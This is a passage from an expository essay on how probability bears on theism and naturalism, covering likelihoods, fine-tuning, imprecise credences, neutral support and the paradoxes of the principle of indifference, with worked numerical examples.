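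One can do the same with the seven of diamonds. The hypothesis that the pack contains 52 sevens of diamonds gives the draw a probability of 1, so the draw favours this hypothesis over a standard pack by 52 to 1. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, describes the usual defence. A person who finds the trick pack hard to believe can give it a low prior, so that it stays improbable after the draw. But the evidence still favours it. The post also reports that some people at a conference session suggested simply not proposing implausible alternatives. It does not accept this suggestion, which is weak because setting a hypothesis aside as implausible before seeing the evidence amounts to giving it a low prior without stating the number.

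I think the card example doesn't refute the law of likelihood. The draw favours the trick pack by 52 to 1, and someone who already seriously suspected the pack should become much more suspicious. The result seems absurd only because such packs are rare, and Sober accepts that kind of frequency as a basis for a prior. There is no such frequency for the hypothesis that God willed a particular experimental result.

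In *Of simulations and conscious universes*, forthcoming in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* according to PhilPeople, Miles Donahue uses an example about a demon to show where the penalty for a made-to-fit hypothesis appears. Someone tosses a coin ten times and gets a particular sequence of heads and tails, which had a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. Is this evidence that a demon meddled with the coin?

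If a meddling demon is equally likely to prefer any sequence, the observed one has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the demon hypothesis too, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Supposing that the demon prefers the sequence that came up raises the likelihood to 1. But there are 1,024 hypotheses of this kind, one for each sequence, and they have to share the prior probability that a demon meddled. If that probability is one in a million, each specific demon has a prior of about one in a billion. After the tosses, the demon who prefers the observed sequence has a probability of about one in a million, the same as the probability of a meddling demon before them.

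The extra detail raises the likelihood by a factor of 1,024 and lowers the prior by the same factor, but someone who compares only likelihoods leaves out the change in the prior. The two factors are equal only because the prior was divided equally among the sequences, which is itself an assumption about priors. If a quarter of the probability of a meddling demon belonged to demons who like ten heads in a row, then ten heads would be 256 times as probable given a demon as given chance, and would be real evidence of a demon.

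### Fine-tuning and the versions of a hypothesis

The fine-tuning argument for theism starts from the claim that only a tiny fraction of the possible values of the constants of physics and the initial conditions of the universe would allow life. If neutrons were 1 per cent heavier, the universe would contain only hydrogen, and if they were 1 per cent lighter, it would contain only neutrons. The cosmologist Luke Barnes puts the probability of a life-permitting universe, given naturalism, at 1 in 10¹³⁶, though this figure depends on how one spreads probability over the possible values. Defenders of the argument say that a universe with life in it would be much more probable given a good God.

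Many of them state the conclusion modestly. A reading for an edX online course says that the argument is meant to show only that certain facts are evidence for theism, not that God exists or that belief in God is reasonable all things considered. Likelihoodists allow this kind of conclusion.

Naturalism, however, covers several views, just as its negation does. Some naturalists think there is only one universe, and others think there are very many, with different constants, so that some are bound to permit life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence has a probability of 0.001 on single-universe naturalism and 0.5 on multiverse naturalism. The likelihood on naturalism as a whole is an average of the two, weighted by how probable each version is if naturalism is true. If the single-universe version has a weight of 0.9 and the multiverse version 0.1, the average is

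$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051$$

With equal weights it is about 0.25. The table compares several weights with a likelihood of 0.1 on theism.

| Weight of the multiverse version | Likelihood on naturalism | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | Theism, by about 17 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.051 | Theism, by about 2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Naturalism, by 2.5 to 1 |

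Two people can agree on the likelihood of every specific version of naturalism and still disagree about whether fine-tuning counts for or against naturalism, if they weight the versions differently. A likelihoodist can use these weights without saying how probable naturalism is, but they are still priors for its versions and need a basis too.

A likelihoodist can avoid the weights by comparing specific versions. With these numbers, the evidence favours theism over single-universe naturalism by 100 to 1, and multiverse naturalism over theism by 5 to 1. Both comparisons hold whatever one's priors, but neither is about naturalism as such. If theism gave the evidence a probability of 0.6, the evidence would favour theism over naturalism on any weights, because no version of naturalism gives it more than 0.5 and an average can't exceed its highest value. This result needs no priors, but it holds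 only when one hypothesis gives the evidence a higher probability than every version of the other does. Giving each hypothesis the likelihood of its best version would not help, since theism's best version would be that God willed exactly these constants.

Evidence also changes the weights. If the multiverse version starts with a weight of 0.1, it has about 98 per cent of naturalism's remaining probability after we update on fine-tuning. An atheist who accepts these numbers should become almost certain that there are many universes. *Simulations all the way up!*, a paper in *Analytic Philosophy*, similarly argues that fine-tuning gives atheists a reason to believe that we live in a computer simulation.

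The likelihood on theism is also an average. Collins (2008), in *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design*, defends the fine-tuning argument but concedes that fine-tuning gives no reason to believe a generic design hypothesis. A designer we know nothing about might have wanted any kind of universe. So theists need some reason to expect that God would want this kind, and critics say that nobody can tell how probable that is. Donahue (2025), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, rejects the option of defining God as a being who intends to make a fine-tuned universe. He argues instead that there are reasons to think the probability that God would want such a universe is not terribly low.

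The same is true of Plantinga's claim about reliable minds. Fitelson and Sober note that if God sets evolution going and never intervenes, reliable minds are exactly as probable as they are under evolution alone. The likelihood ratio for that version of theism is therefore 1.

Neels finds weights on the naturalist side of Plantinga's argument too. Plantinga divided the possible relations between beliefs and actions into five:

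- Beliefs have no causal connection with actions.
- Beliefs are effects of actions and not causes of them.
- Beliefs cause actions, but what they are about makes no difference.
- What beliefs are about affects actions, in ways that harm survival.
- What beliefs are about affects actions, in ways that help survival.

Plantinga thinks reliable minds are improbable on all but the last of the five possibilities, where their probability may be somewhat above one half. Suppose the figures are 0.1 for each of the first four and 0.6 for the last. If all five are equally probable, the likelihood of reliable minds on evolutionary naturalism is 0.2. Neels thinks most people accept the last possibility as common sense. For someone who gives it a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01, the likelihood is 0.58. Such a person can accept all of Plantinga's judgments about the separate cases and still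 deny that reliable minds are improbable if evolutionary naturalism is true.

### Theism and four other explanations of fine-tuning

In *Of simulations and conscious universes*, Donahue objects that the fine-tuning argument usually compares theism only with one form of naturalism or another. He likens this to a prosecutor showing that the evidence makes murder by the defendant more likely than suicide. A jury should not convict on that basis, because an accident or a different murderer may be more likely still. He therefore compares theism with four other explanations and argues that none is better than theism. He also argues, with less confidence, that theism is better than each of them.

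One hypothesis is that our universe is a computer simulation whose makers chose its physics. If the makers' world has the same physics as ours, it is fine-tuned too, and its fine-tuning remains unexplained. If its physics is different, we have little idea what its inhabitants would want, and they would probably find it easier to copy their own physics than to invent ours. One could add that they like both life and novel physics, but this is like assuming that the demon prefers the observed sequence.

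The philosopher Philip Goff proposes that the universe is a conscious agent, which chose constants that permit life because life is valuable. Goff argues that suffering counts less against this view than against theism, because the universe, unlike God, has limited power. Donahue replies that the universe could have prevented the Holocaust without breaking any law of physics. Goff could answer that the universe can set the constants but nothing else. But some initial conditions, such as the very low entropy (roughly, disorder) of the early universe, also seem to be fine-tuned, and a universe that can't set them leaves part of the evidence unexplained. Goff could say that the universe can set those too, but can't control later events. This restores the likelihood but adds another stipulation, which lowers the prior.

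Another view, axiarchism, holds that the universe exists because it is good that it should. Its best-known defender is John Leslie. Donahue treats the evidence as equally probable on axiarchism and on theism, so the law of likelihood favors neither. His case against axiarchism concerns its prior. He argues that goodness is an abstract object and abstract objects don't cause anything, whereas explaining an event by someone's reasons for acting is familiar from everyday life. Leslie thinks a mind that creates a universe by willing it is just as mysterious.

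The last alternative comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who suggests that some laws of nature direct the universe towards life and consciousness. Donahue objects that such laws could have been directed at anything. If the hypothesis is only that there are laws of this kind, a life-permitting universe is as improbable as it is by chance, which is 1 in 10¹³⁶ on Barnes's figure. If the hypothesis is that the laws are directed at life, a life-permitting universe becomes probable, but the hypothesis has a prior of about 1 in 10¹³⁶.

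Donahue recognises that the same objection threatens theism. "Some agent designed the universe" makes life no more probable than chance does, while "a perfectly good and all-powerful agent designed it" might have a tiny prior, because a designer's power could be limited in countless ways but unlimited in only one. He answers that unlimited power, knowledge and goodness make a simple hypothesis, which should not be given merely the same prior as each limited one. Whether simplicity justifies this is a question about priors, which can't be settled by the fine-tuning evidence.

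Theism could also be more probable than each of its rivals and still be improbable. Donahue gives the example of four alternatives, each with a posterior of 15 per cent. Together they have a probability of 60 per cent, which leaves at most 40 per cent for theism.

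## Ranges of probability, or no probability at all

Ruth's prior for naturalism has so far been exactly 0.5. If Omar asked why it isn't 0.48 or 0.53, she would probably have no answer. She could say instead that her prior is a range, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.6, or that naturalism has no prior probability. She could still apply Bayes' theorem to a range, but not without a prior.

### Opinions as sets of probabilities

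Isaac Levi argued that a rational person's opinion may consist of a set of coherent probability assignments, and James M. Joyce is a leading defender of the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact credence in every proposition and conditionalizes on new evidence. The person is more confident of one claim than of another only if every member is. If Ruth's committee gives naturalism credences from 0.3 to 0.6, she doesn't consider naturalism more probable than heads on a fair coin, less probable, or equally probable.

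This is different from a credence of 0.5. If the coin had a 51 per cent chance of landing heads, someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 in naturalism would think heads more probable than naturalism, but Ruth would still have no view about which was more probable.

Levi distinguished having a range of credences from having an exact credence without knowing what it is. Joyce's argument for ranges is about evidence, not self-knowledge. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates this argument with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first contains fifty black and fifty white marbles, so the credence that a marble drawn at random is black should be 0.5. The second contains only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. For the third, there is no information about the colours. Joyce thinks only the evidence about the first urn justifies an exact credence,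 and that anyone who gives an exact figure for the others is acting as if they had evidence they lack.

Many people seem to make this distinction when they bet. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability assignment fits both preferences if people want to maximise expected winnings, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. If the probability of blue is instead a range from 0 to 2/3, a dislike of unknown odds explains both. But this is evidence about how people choose, not how they should reason, and some experimenters have found the pattern less common than others had thought.

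### What evidence does to a range

The arithmetic is the same whether a range represents one person's opinion or the limits on what different people may believe. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, a likelihood ratio of 100 turns priors between 0.1 and 0.9 into posteriors between 0.917 and 0.999. The prior odds run from 1/9 to 9, and the evidence multiplies both ends by 100, to about 11 and 900. The highest odds are still 81 times the lowest. The range of probabilities narrows only because odds of 11 and 900 both correspond to probabilities close to 1.

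With naturalism, people disagree about the likelihood ratio as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasonable priors run from 0.05 to 0.5 and reasonable likelihood ratios from 5 to 50.

| Prior for naturalism | Posterior if L = 5 | Posterior if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Everyone here agrees that the evidence favours naturalism by at least 5 to 1, yet the posteriors for naturalism range from 0.21 to 0.98, a wider range than the priors. The lowest likelihood ratio would have to be above 19 for every posterior to exceed 0.5, and above 171 for every posterior to exceed 0.9.

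More evidence doesn't always narrow the range of probabilities, because disagreements about likelihoods multiply. If each of five independent facts favours naturalism by somewhere between 1.2 and 2 to 1, together they favour it by somewhere between 2.5 and 32 to 1.

A committee can be more informative than two separate ranges, because it records which priors go with which likelihoods. Suppose that the members with a prior of 0.05 all accept a likelihood ratio of 50, and those with a prior of 0.5 all accept a ratio of 5. The posteriors are then 0.72 and 0.83, so every member thinks naturalism probable. Real opinions may not follow this pattern, since someone who starts out doubtful about naturalism may well also doubt that the evidence favours it strongly.

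### Why complete agnosticism cannot learn

A person with no idea how probable naturalism is might want to allow every prior above 0 and below 1. No evidence short of proof or refutation could then change that range, although allowing every prior looks like the most modest position.

The prior odds now include every positive number, and multiplying them all by 100 gives the same set. Each committee member does learn, and the one who started at 0.5 rises to 0.99. But whenever one member gives up a credence, another who started lower takes it. For example, the member who is now at 0.001 started at about 0.00001. The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1.

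Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias that lands heads on 500 of 1,000 tosses. This seems to be excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair. But if the set contains every way of spreading credence over the possible biases, then even after these tosses, for any number between 0 and 1, some member assigns that probability to heads on the next toss.

Joyce accepts this result. He says that a person who knows nothing about the coin also has no view about how the tosses should change their opinion, and so "cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". His position is consistent, but it means that someone who is completely agnostic about the prior for naturalism must remain agnostic whatever anyone discovers.

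Susanna Rinard concludes that the full range is never a legitimate state of opinion. Cutting off the ends is enough if everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio, as in Huemer's example, but not in the coin case. Vallinder proves that if the members' credences in heads on the first toss must lie between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, their later credences will still cover that whole interval, because some members barely respond to new evidence. A member who starts as if they had already seen a million tosses, with 200,000 heads, still gives heads a probability of 0.2003 after the 1,000 real tosses.

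Limiting how stubborn the members of the set can be would solve the problem. If no member may start as if it had seen more than ten tosses, then after the 1,000 real ones all their credences lie between 0.495 and 0.505. But the evidence gives no reason to choose ten as the limit. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that this failure to learn is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Even so, somebody has to justify choosing a particular set from that class. Vallinder thinks this choice will be largely subjective, in which case ranges lose much of their advantage over a subjective Bayesian's exact priors.

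Naturalism resembles the coin because its likelihoods depend on the weights of its versions. In the fine-tuning example, the evidence had a probability of 0.001 on single-universe naturalism, 0.5 on multiverse naturalism and 0.1 on theism. If the multiverse version can have any weight, the likelihood ratio of naturalism to theism runs from 0.01 to 5. If theism is the only rival and the prior for naturalism runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the posterior for naturalism runs from 0.001 to 0.98. Limiting the prior does little to narrow this range unless the weights are limited too.

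### White's coin

Roger White bases an objection on evidence that widens a range. Suppose a friend picks a claim Ruth knows nothing about and finds out whether it is true. The friend writes whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings, so that Ruth can't tell which side is heads, and tosses the coin. It lands with the claim facing up.

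If the claim is true, the coin has landed heads, and if it is false, the coin has landed tails. So Ruth's credence in heads must now equal her credence in the claim. If her credence in the claim runs from 0 to 1, her credence in heads, which was exactly 0.5 before the toss, now does too. The same would have happened if the negation had landed uppermost. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

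White finds it absurd that a sentence about which Ruth knows nothing could make her lose her confidence that a fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails. She also knew beforehand that it would. According to the Reflection Principle, people's present opinions should match the opinions they expect to have later, so her credence in heads should apparently have ranged from 0 to 1 all along. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that anyone who accepts this principle must give up Joyce's account.

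Defenders of ranges reply that the sentence carries information about the coin. If Ruth were exactly 0.9 confident of the claim, seeing it land uppermost should make her 0.9 confident of heads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart and Titelbaum argue that exact credences also give surprising results when people learn that one thing is true if and only if another is. The Reflection Principle also holds for each committee member. The member with a credence of 0.9 in the claim moves to 0.9 for heads if the claim lands uppermost and to 0.1 if the negation does, which averages to 0.5. Ruth's range is the same after either outcome, but individual members move in opposite directions depending on which sentence lands uppermost.

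This reply shows that dilation is coherent, though it is still a drawback, because people normally expect evidence to leave them better informed. Dilation could easily arise in arguments about God. If Ruth has no idea whether God would want a universe with life in it, learning that the universe contains life might widen her range of probabilities for theism.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence even in cases that seem to favour a range. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, and Elga says that the same seems true of any exact probability that there is a God.

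His argument uses two bets on a proposition H. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person learns that they will be offered A and then immediately B. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so nobody should reject both.

Nobody who has exact credences and cares only about expected winnings will reject both bets. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60 per cent, and bet B if it is above 40 per cent, so at least one of them is always attractive. But if the credence in H runs from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet is worth taking on some probabilities in that range and not on others. The natural rule is that a person may then accept or reject the bet. This allows them to reject A and then B, and so turn down a certain $5.

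One could instead require people to bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of using ranges, because evidence too vague to fix an exact probability should also be too vague to fix an exact price for a ticket.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule on which people choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. People who apply this rule to each bet alone reject both, because the expected value of A could be as low as −$5 and that of B as low as −$7.50. If they apply it to the whole sequence, they accept both, which is worth $5 whatever the probability of H. So a person who plans ahead can avoid the mistake without an exact credence, though Bradley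 and Steele think the rule gives odd results in other cases.

Even if Elga is right, the limits on rational priors could still hold. He points out that his conclusion allows different people to have different exact credences on the same evidence. Huemer's range from 0.1 to 0.9 would then be the range of permissible exact priors, and each person would have to pick one.

### Comparisons without numbers

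People may be able to rank hypotheses even if they can't assign them numerical probabilities. Pruss (2012), in *A method for probabilistic reasoning, with an application to closure and naturalism*, thinks such comparisons are more reliable than asking oneself what prior to give naturalism. He argues that some physical phenomenon has no physical explanation, because a physical explanation of why there are any physical states at all would have to cite a physical state. So some physical phenomenon has either a nonphysical explanation or no explanation at all.

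Pruss judges a nonphysical explanation to be at least as probable as the lack of any explanation. He adds that some phenomena might have a nonphysical explanation and others none, so the two probabilities sum to more than 1. The probability of a nonphysical explanation must therefore exceed one half, which makes naturalism probably false before any further evidence.

The reasoning is valid and requires no exact prior. But many naturalists would reject the comparison, because they think it more plausible that the physical world simply exists than that something nonphysical produced it. The two sides disagree about which claim is more plausible before the evidence, and that is a disagreement about priors even if neither side uses numbers.

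### Hypotheses with no probability

Some philosophers hold that a hypothesis can lack even a vague probability. According to Huemer in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Peter Achinstein holds that people cannot say how much reason they have to believe a proposition without specific empirical evidence about it. On this view naturalism would have no intrinsic probability.

Huemer replies that the demand makes sense for physical chances but not for epistemic probability. Nobody can know a coin's bias without evidence about the coin. But an epistemic probability describes how much reason a person has now to believe something, and people can describe that even when they lack facts about the world. If Ruth has no reason to believe either of two alternatives, she has as much reason to believe one as the other.

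Plantinga, by contrast, thought the probability that human minds are reliable if evolutionary naturalism is true was either low or inscrutable, meaning that people can't tell what it is. An inscrutable probability might have a definite value, as Keynes allowed, or it might have none. Either way, we can't calculate the likelihood ratio. If reliable minds are certain given theism, and their probability given evolutionary naturalism could be anything from 0 to 1, then they can't be evidence for evolutionary naturalism, but they could be anything from no evidence to decisive evidence against it.

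In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton gives a more systematic reason to withhold probabilities. He thinks no rules of inductive reasoning apply everywhere. Probabilities are appropriate where background facts warrant them, as when a machine tosses coins in a way that favours neither side. Elsewhere they produce strong conclusions from almost nothing.

Norton's example is Peter van Inwagen's answer to why there is anything at all. Only one possible world is empty, and infinitely many contain something. If one spreads probability roughly evenly over the worlds, the probability that nothing exists is 0. Norton calls this a fallacy, because a person who began with no information about what exists ends up certain that something does. Priors for theism and naturalism are open to the same suspicion, because they too concern reality as a whole.

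Norton illustrates complete ignorance with Keynes's example of a man who may come from France, Ireland or Great Britain. With no reason to favour any of the three, one might give each a probability of 1/3. But if one treats Ireland and Great Britain as a single alternative, the British Isles, France gets 1/2. Norton keeps the equal treatment but gives up the probabilities, and assigns the same degree of support, *I*, to everything that could be either true or false.

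| Claim about the man's country | Three equal alternatives | Two equal alternatives | Norton |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1/3 | 1/2 | *I* |
| Ireland | 1/3 | Not fixed | *I* |
| Ireland or Great Britain | 2/3 | 1/2 | *I* |
| One of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*I* can't be a probability. If it were, the support for "Ireland or Great Britain" would be the sum of the support for each, so *I* would equal 2*I* and so be 0. The three countries would then have a total probability of 0, although the man certainly comes from one of them. Norton calls this relation completely neutral support. Applied to world views, it would give *I* to naturalism, to theism, to the negation of naturalism, and to "theism or aesthetic deism".

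Norton must also answer the Dutch book argument. He objects that it assumes each person has one price at which they would either buy or sell a given bet. Someone might be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if naturalism is true, and to sell the same ticket for $60 or more, but do neither at prices in between. This person has no single price, and so no single credence to which the argument could apply.

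Neutral support has the awkward consequence, however, that for a completely ignorant person, both "a god exists and there is an afterlife" and the less specific "a god exists" get *I*. He can reply that *I* is not a low or middling probability and that people shouldn't expect it to fall as a claim becomes more specific. But anyone who thinks that extra detail always lowers a claim's support, even before there is any evidence, will conclude that nobody is ever as ignorant as his example requires.

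Norton also dislikes sets of probabilities, which he thinks only imitate a kind of reasoning that isn't probabilistic. Still, he accepts that one such system, Peter Walley's theory, gives a result equivalent to his own for complete ignorance. In that case, every claim that might be true or false has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

### Does Huemer's reply work against Norton?

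Huemer replies with the case of the cautious person who gave no probabilities for the first thousand occasions. A rule of assigning probabilities only once there is enough data has the same arbitrariness it was meant to avoid. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks evidence can give a definite probability to a hypothesis that had none. Huemer notes that his argument doesn't apply to people who accept limited ranges of priors.

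It is weaker against Norton. He doesn't favour one prior over another when support is completely neutral, and he doesn't think a large sample creates probabilities by itself. A person may use probabilities once they know facts that warrant them.

Huemer could ask how people know those facts. They learn that a coin-tossing machine is fair partly by observing it, and on Norton's own account that inference needs further facts to warrant it. The regress that Huemer found in priors may therefore return. A follower of Norton could say, as Peirce did of inquiry generally, that people always begin with some beliefs. This answer is reasonable for coins and chemistry but much harder to give for naturalism, since it's unclear what background fact could warrant a probability for a hypothesis about the whole of reality.

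On Norton's view, Ruth shouldn't say that naturalism is probably true, and Omar shouldn't say that it is probably false. Strong evidence wouldn't clearly help either of them, because *I* isn't a number that a likelihood ratio can multiply. If the evidence favoured naturalism by a million to one, priors from 0.1 to 0.9 would all lead to near certainty, while neutral support would give no posterior. Anyone who thinks that such evidence ought to settle the question has a reason to prefer a range, but must then defend the range's limits.

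## The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

In Norton's account, a person who knows nothing relevant has no probabilities. Huemer says that if such a person has no reason to favour either of two alternatives, they are equally probable. This is the principle of indifference, the oldest rule for finding priors without evidence. If it works for views about the whole of reality, Ruth can calculate a prior for naturalism and show Omar the calculation. But the principle can give conflicting probabilities even for playing cards and cubes.

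### From Leibniz to Keynes

In 1678 Gottfried Leibniz described probability as a degree of possibility, and claimed that metaphysics could prove that equally possible cases are equally probable. In *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen suggests that Leibniz was relying on his view that God does nothing without a sufficient reason. On that view, the principle of indifference would describe how nature behaves as well as how people should reason.

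Eighteenth-century scientists applied the idea to the solar system. Each of the six planets then known orbits within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator, although the angle could have been anything up to 90. Daniel Bernoulli gave each planet a 1/12 probability of lying that close by chance. He multiplied these to get about 3 in 10 million for all six, and concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance. Modern fine-tuning arguments have much the same form.

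Pierre-Simon Laplace turned the idea into a definition in 1814. The probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of possible cases, provided we are "equally undecided" about the cases. Laplace thought every event has a cause that makes it inevitable, so for him probability partly measured human ignorance.

Critics object that "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable", which would make the definition circular. Keynes, who named the principle in 1921, stated it in terms of reasons, so that alternatives are equally probable relative to what we know if we know of no reason to assert one rather than another.

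The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this removes the circularity. People almost always have some evidence, and calling it evenly balanced seems to mean that the alternatives are equally probable given it. The worry is less serious for intrinsic probabilities, which leave out all empirical evidence.

### Huemer's argument for the principle

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer argues that the principle is close to an analytic truth, one that is true because of what its words mean. He takes the epistemic probability of a proposition to measure how much reason a person has to believe it. If someone's reasons to believe A and B are not equally strong, they have more reason to believe one of them, and so a reason to prefer it. A person with no reason to prefer either therefore has equal reason to believe each, and A and B are equally probable.

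Huemer concedes that the argument assumes that the amount of reason a person has is a quantity, like weight. Of any two weights, either one is greater or they are equal, but reasons might not be like that. People whose credences are ranges, for example, can't always rank two claims. Keynes himself thought that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs can't be compared. Anyone who agrees with him can accept that a person has no reason to prefer either A or B and still deny that they are equally probable.

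Even if reasons are quantities, the argument doesn't show when a person has no reason to prefer one alternative to another. The paradoxes arise because people seem to have no such reason under several descriptions of the same situation.

### Cards, books and cubes

Suppose that a stranger has a playing card in his pocket and won't say how he chose it. There are 52 possible cards, so the probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. But one could also reason that the card is a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a probability of 1/3, and that a four is either a club or not, which gives each option a probability of 1/2. The probability of the four of clubs is then 1/6.

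*Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) describes a similar problem, which Keynes discussed, about a book whose cover one hasn't seen. With no reason to think the cover is red rather than not red, one gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to green, to yellow and to blue. At most one of these four claims can be true, so their probabilities should not sum to more than 1, but they sum to 2.

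These cases seem easy to dismiss because "not red" and "something else" lump many alternatives together. Van Fraassen's cube factory is harder to dismiss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that a cube has a side of less than half a foot?

| What one treats as evenly spread | Full range | Cubes with a side under half a foot | Probability |
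|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 foot | Under 1/2 foot | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 square foot | Under 1/4 square foot | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | Under 1/8 cubic foot | 1/8 |

Every row describes the same cubes, and no row groups the alternatives in an obviously artificial way. One could also spread probability evenly over any other positive power of the length. The square root, for example, gives a probability of 0.71, and a suitable power can give any answer strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who may apply the principle to any variable is therefore as free as a subjective Bayesian to choose this probability.

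### Bertrand's chord

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published paradoxes of this kind in 1888. In the best known, someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? There are at least three ways to calculate it:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circle. The chord is longer if it ends on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
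- Let the distance from the chord to the centre be anything from 0 to the radius. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Let the midpoint of the chord fall anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer if its midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Most commentators have replied that the problem is incomplete, because nobody has said how the chord was drawn. Van Fraassen points out that this reply amounts to giving up the principle, which was meant to supply probabilities when we have not been told which quantity to treat as evenly spread.

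### Infinite ranges and fine-tuning

Another problem arises when there are infinitely many alternatives. Suppose somebody has picked a whole number, and we have no reason to favour any number over another. The principle of indifference then gives every number the same probability. If that probability is above 0, the total for enough numbers exceeds 1. For example, if each number has a probability of one in a billion, the first two billion numbers have a total probability of 2. If each number has a probability of 0, the probabilities sum to 0, although they should sum to 1 because somebody certainly picked a number.

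The second result contradicts countable additivity, the standard axiom that extends the addition rule to infinite lists of alternatives. Gallow (2020), in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, describes two responses open to defenders of indifference. They could give up that axiom and add probabilities only for finite lists, or they could follow the philosopher Jon Williamson and require people to spread their credences fairly evenly instead of perfectly evenly. Williamson's approach keeps the axiom, but many distributions are fairly even, and they give different answers.

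A quantity with no upper limit has the same problem. If each interval of length 1 between 0 and infinity has the same probability, there are infinitely many such intervals, so their probabilities can't sum to 1.

Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup raised this problem for fine-tuning arguments in 2001. Suppose that life is possible only if some constant of physics lies between 5 and 6, and that the constant could have had any positive value. If probability is spread evenly over all those values, the probability of a life-permitting value is 0. It would also be 0 if life were possible for every value from 0 to a trillion, because any finite interval is a zero share of an infinite range. Life would then be just as good evidence of a designer in the second case, where the constant need not be finely tuned, as in the first. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup concluded that the probabilities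 in such arguments make no sense.

Defenders of the argument can limit the range, for example to the values for which physicists can calculate what would happen. The size of the range affects the strength of the evidence. If the constant can be anything up to 100, a life-permitting value has a probability of 0.01, but if it can be anything up to a million, the probability is one in a million. Suppose theism gives a life-permitting value a probability of 0.1. The evidence then favours theism over a single undesigned universe by 10 to 1 with the smaller range and by 100,000 to 1 with the larger. Physics may provide a reason for a particular limit, such as the energy at which current theories stop working, but it is not obvious that the constants could only have had values within that limit.

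Defenders could also assign lower probabilities to larger values, so that the probabilities sum to 1 even over an infinite range. They would then need a reason for choosing this distribution, and the principle of indifference can't provide one.

### Natural partitions

One way to save the principle is to apply it only where one partition is clearly right. Huemer says that the partition behind the answer of 1/52 is plainly more natural than the one behind 1/6, even though nobody has a general account of how to divide up possibilities. But in Sue's journey, his counterpart of the cube factory, the duration and the speed of a car trip seem equally natural. He allows that such cases may have no known answer, or no answer at all.

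This version of the principle supports many ordinary judgments. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Without further evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that the gardener did it, and Schwarz asks what rule someone that confident would break if not the principle of indifference. He suggests that equally simple and equally specific hypotheses deserve equal priors. This requires a privileged language for measuring simplicity, which he doesn't know how to define. He also says it is completely unclear what his proposal implies about the cube factory.

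Keynes limited the principle more strictly, to a finite number of alternatives that can't be split into further alternatives of the same kind. This excludes "not red", which divides into blue, green and so on. It also excludes ranges of length, since any range contains smaller ones. For problems about lines and areas, he suggested cutting the line into a finite number of short segments and treating each as indivisible.

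Ramsey objected in his 1922 review that these safeguards don't prevent one of the contradictions Keynes discussed, about the density of a substance and the volume of a fixed mass of it. In the cube factory, for example, if one divides the range of lengths into 1,000 equal segments, 500 of them lie below half a foot, but if one divides the range of volumes the same way, only 125 contain cubes with sides that short. So using finitely many segments doesn't settle which quantity to divide.

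A natural partition can also have unwelcome results. In Huemer's example of a process that produces A or B, it seems natural to treat all sequences of A's and B's as equally probable, but then past outcomes are no evidence about the next one. If one instead treats all proportions of A's as equally probable, a long run of A's makes another A very likely. So the principle of indifference leads to both rival assignments Huemer compared.

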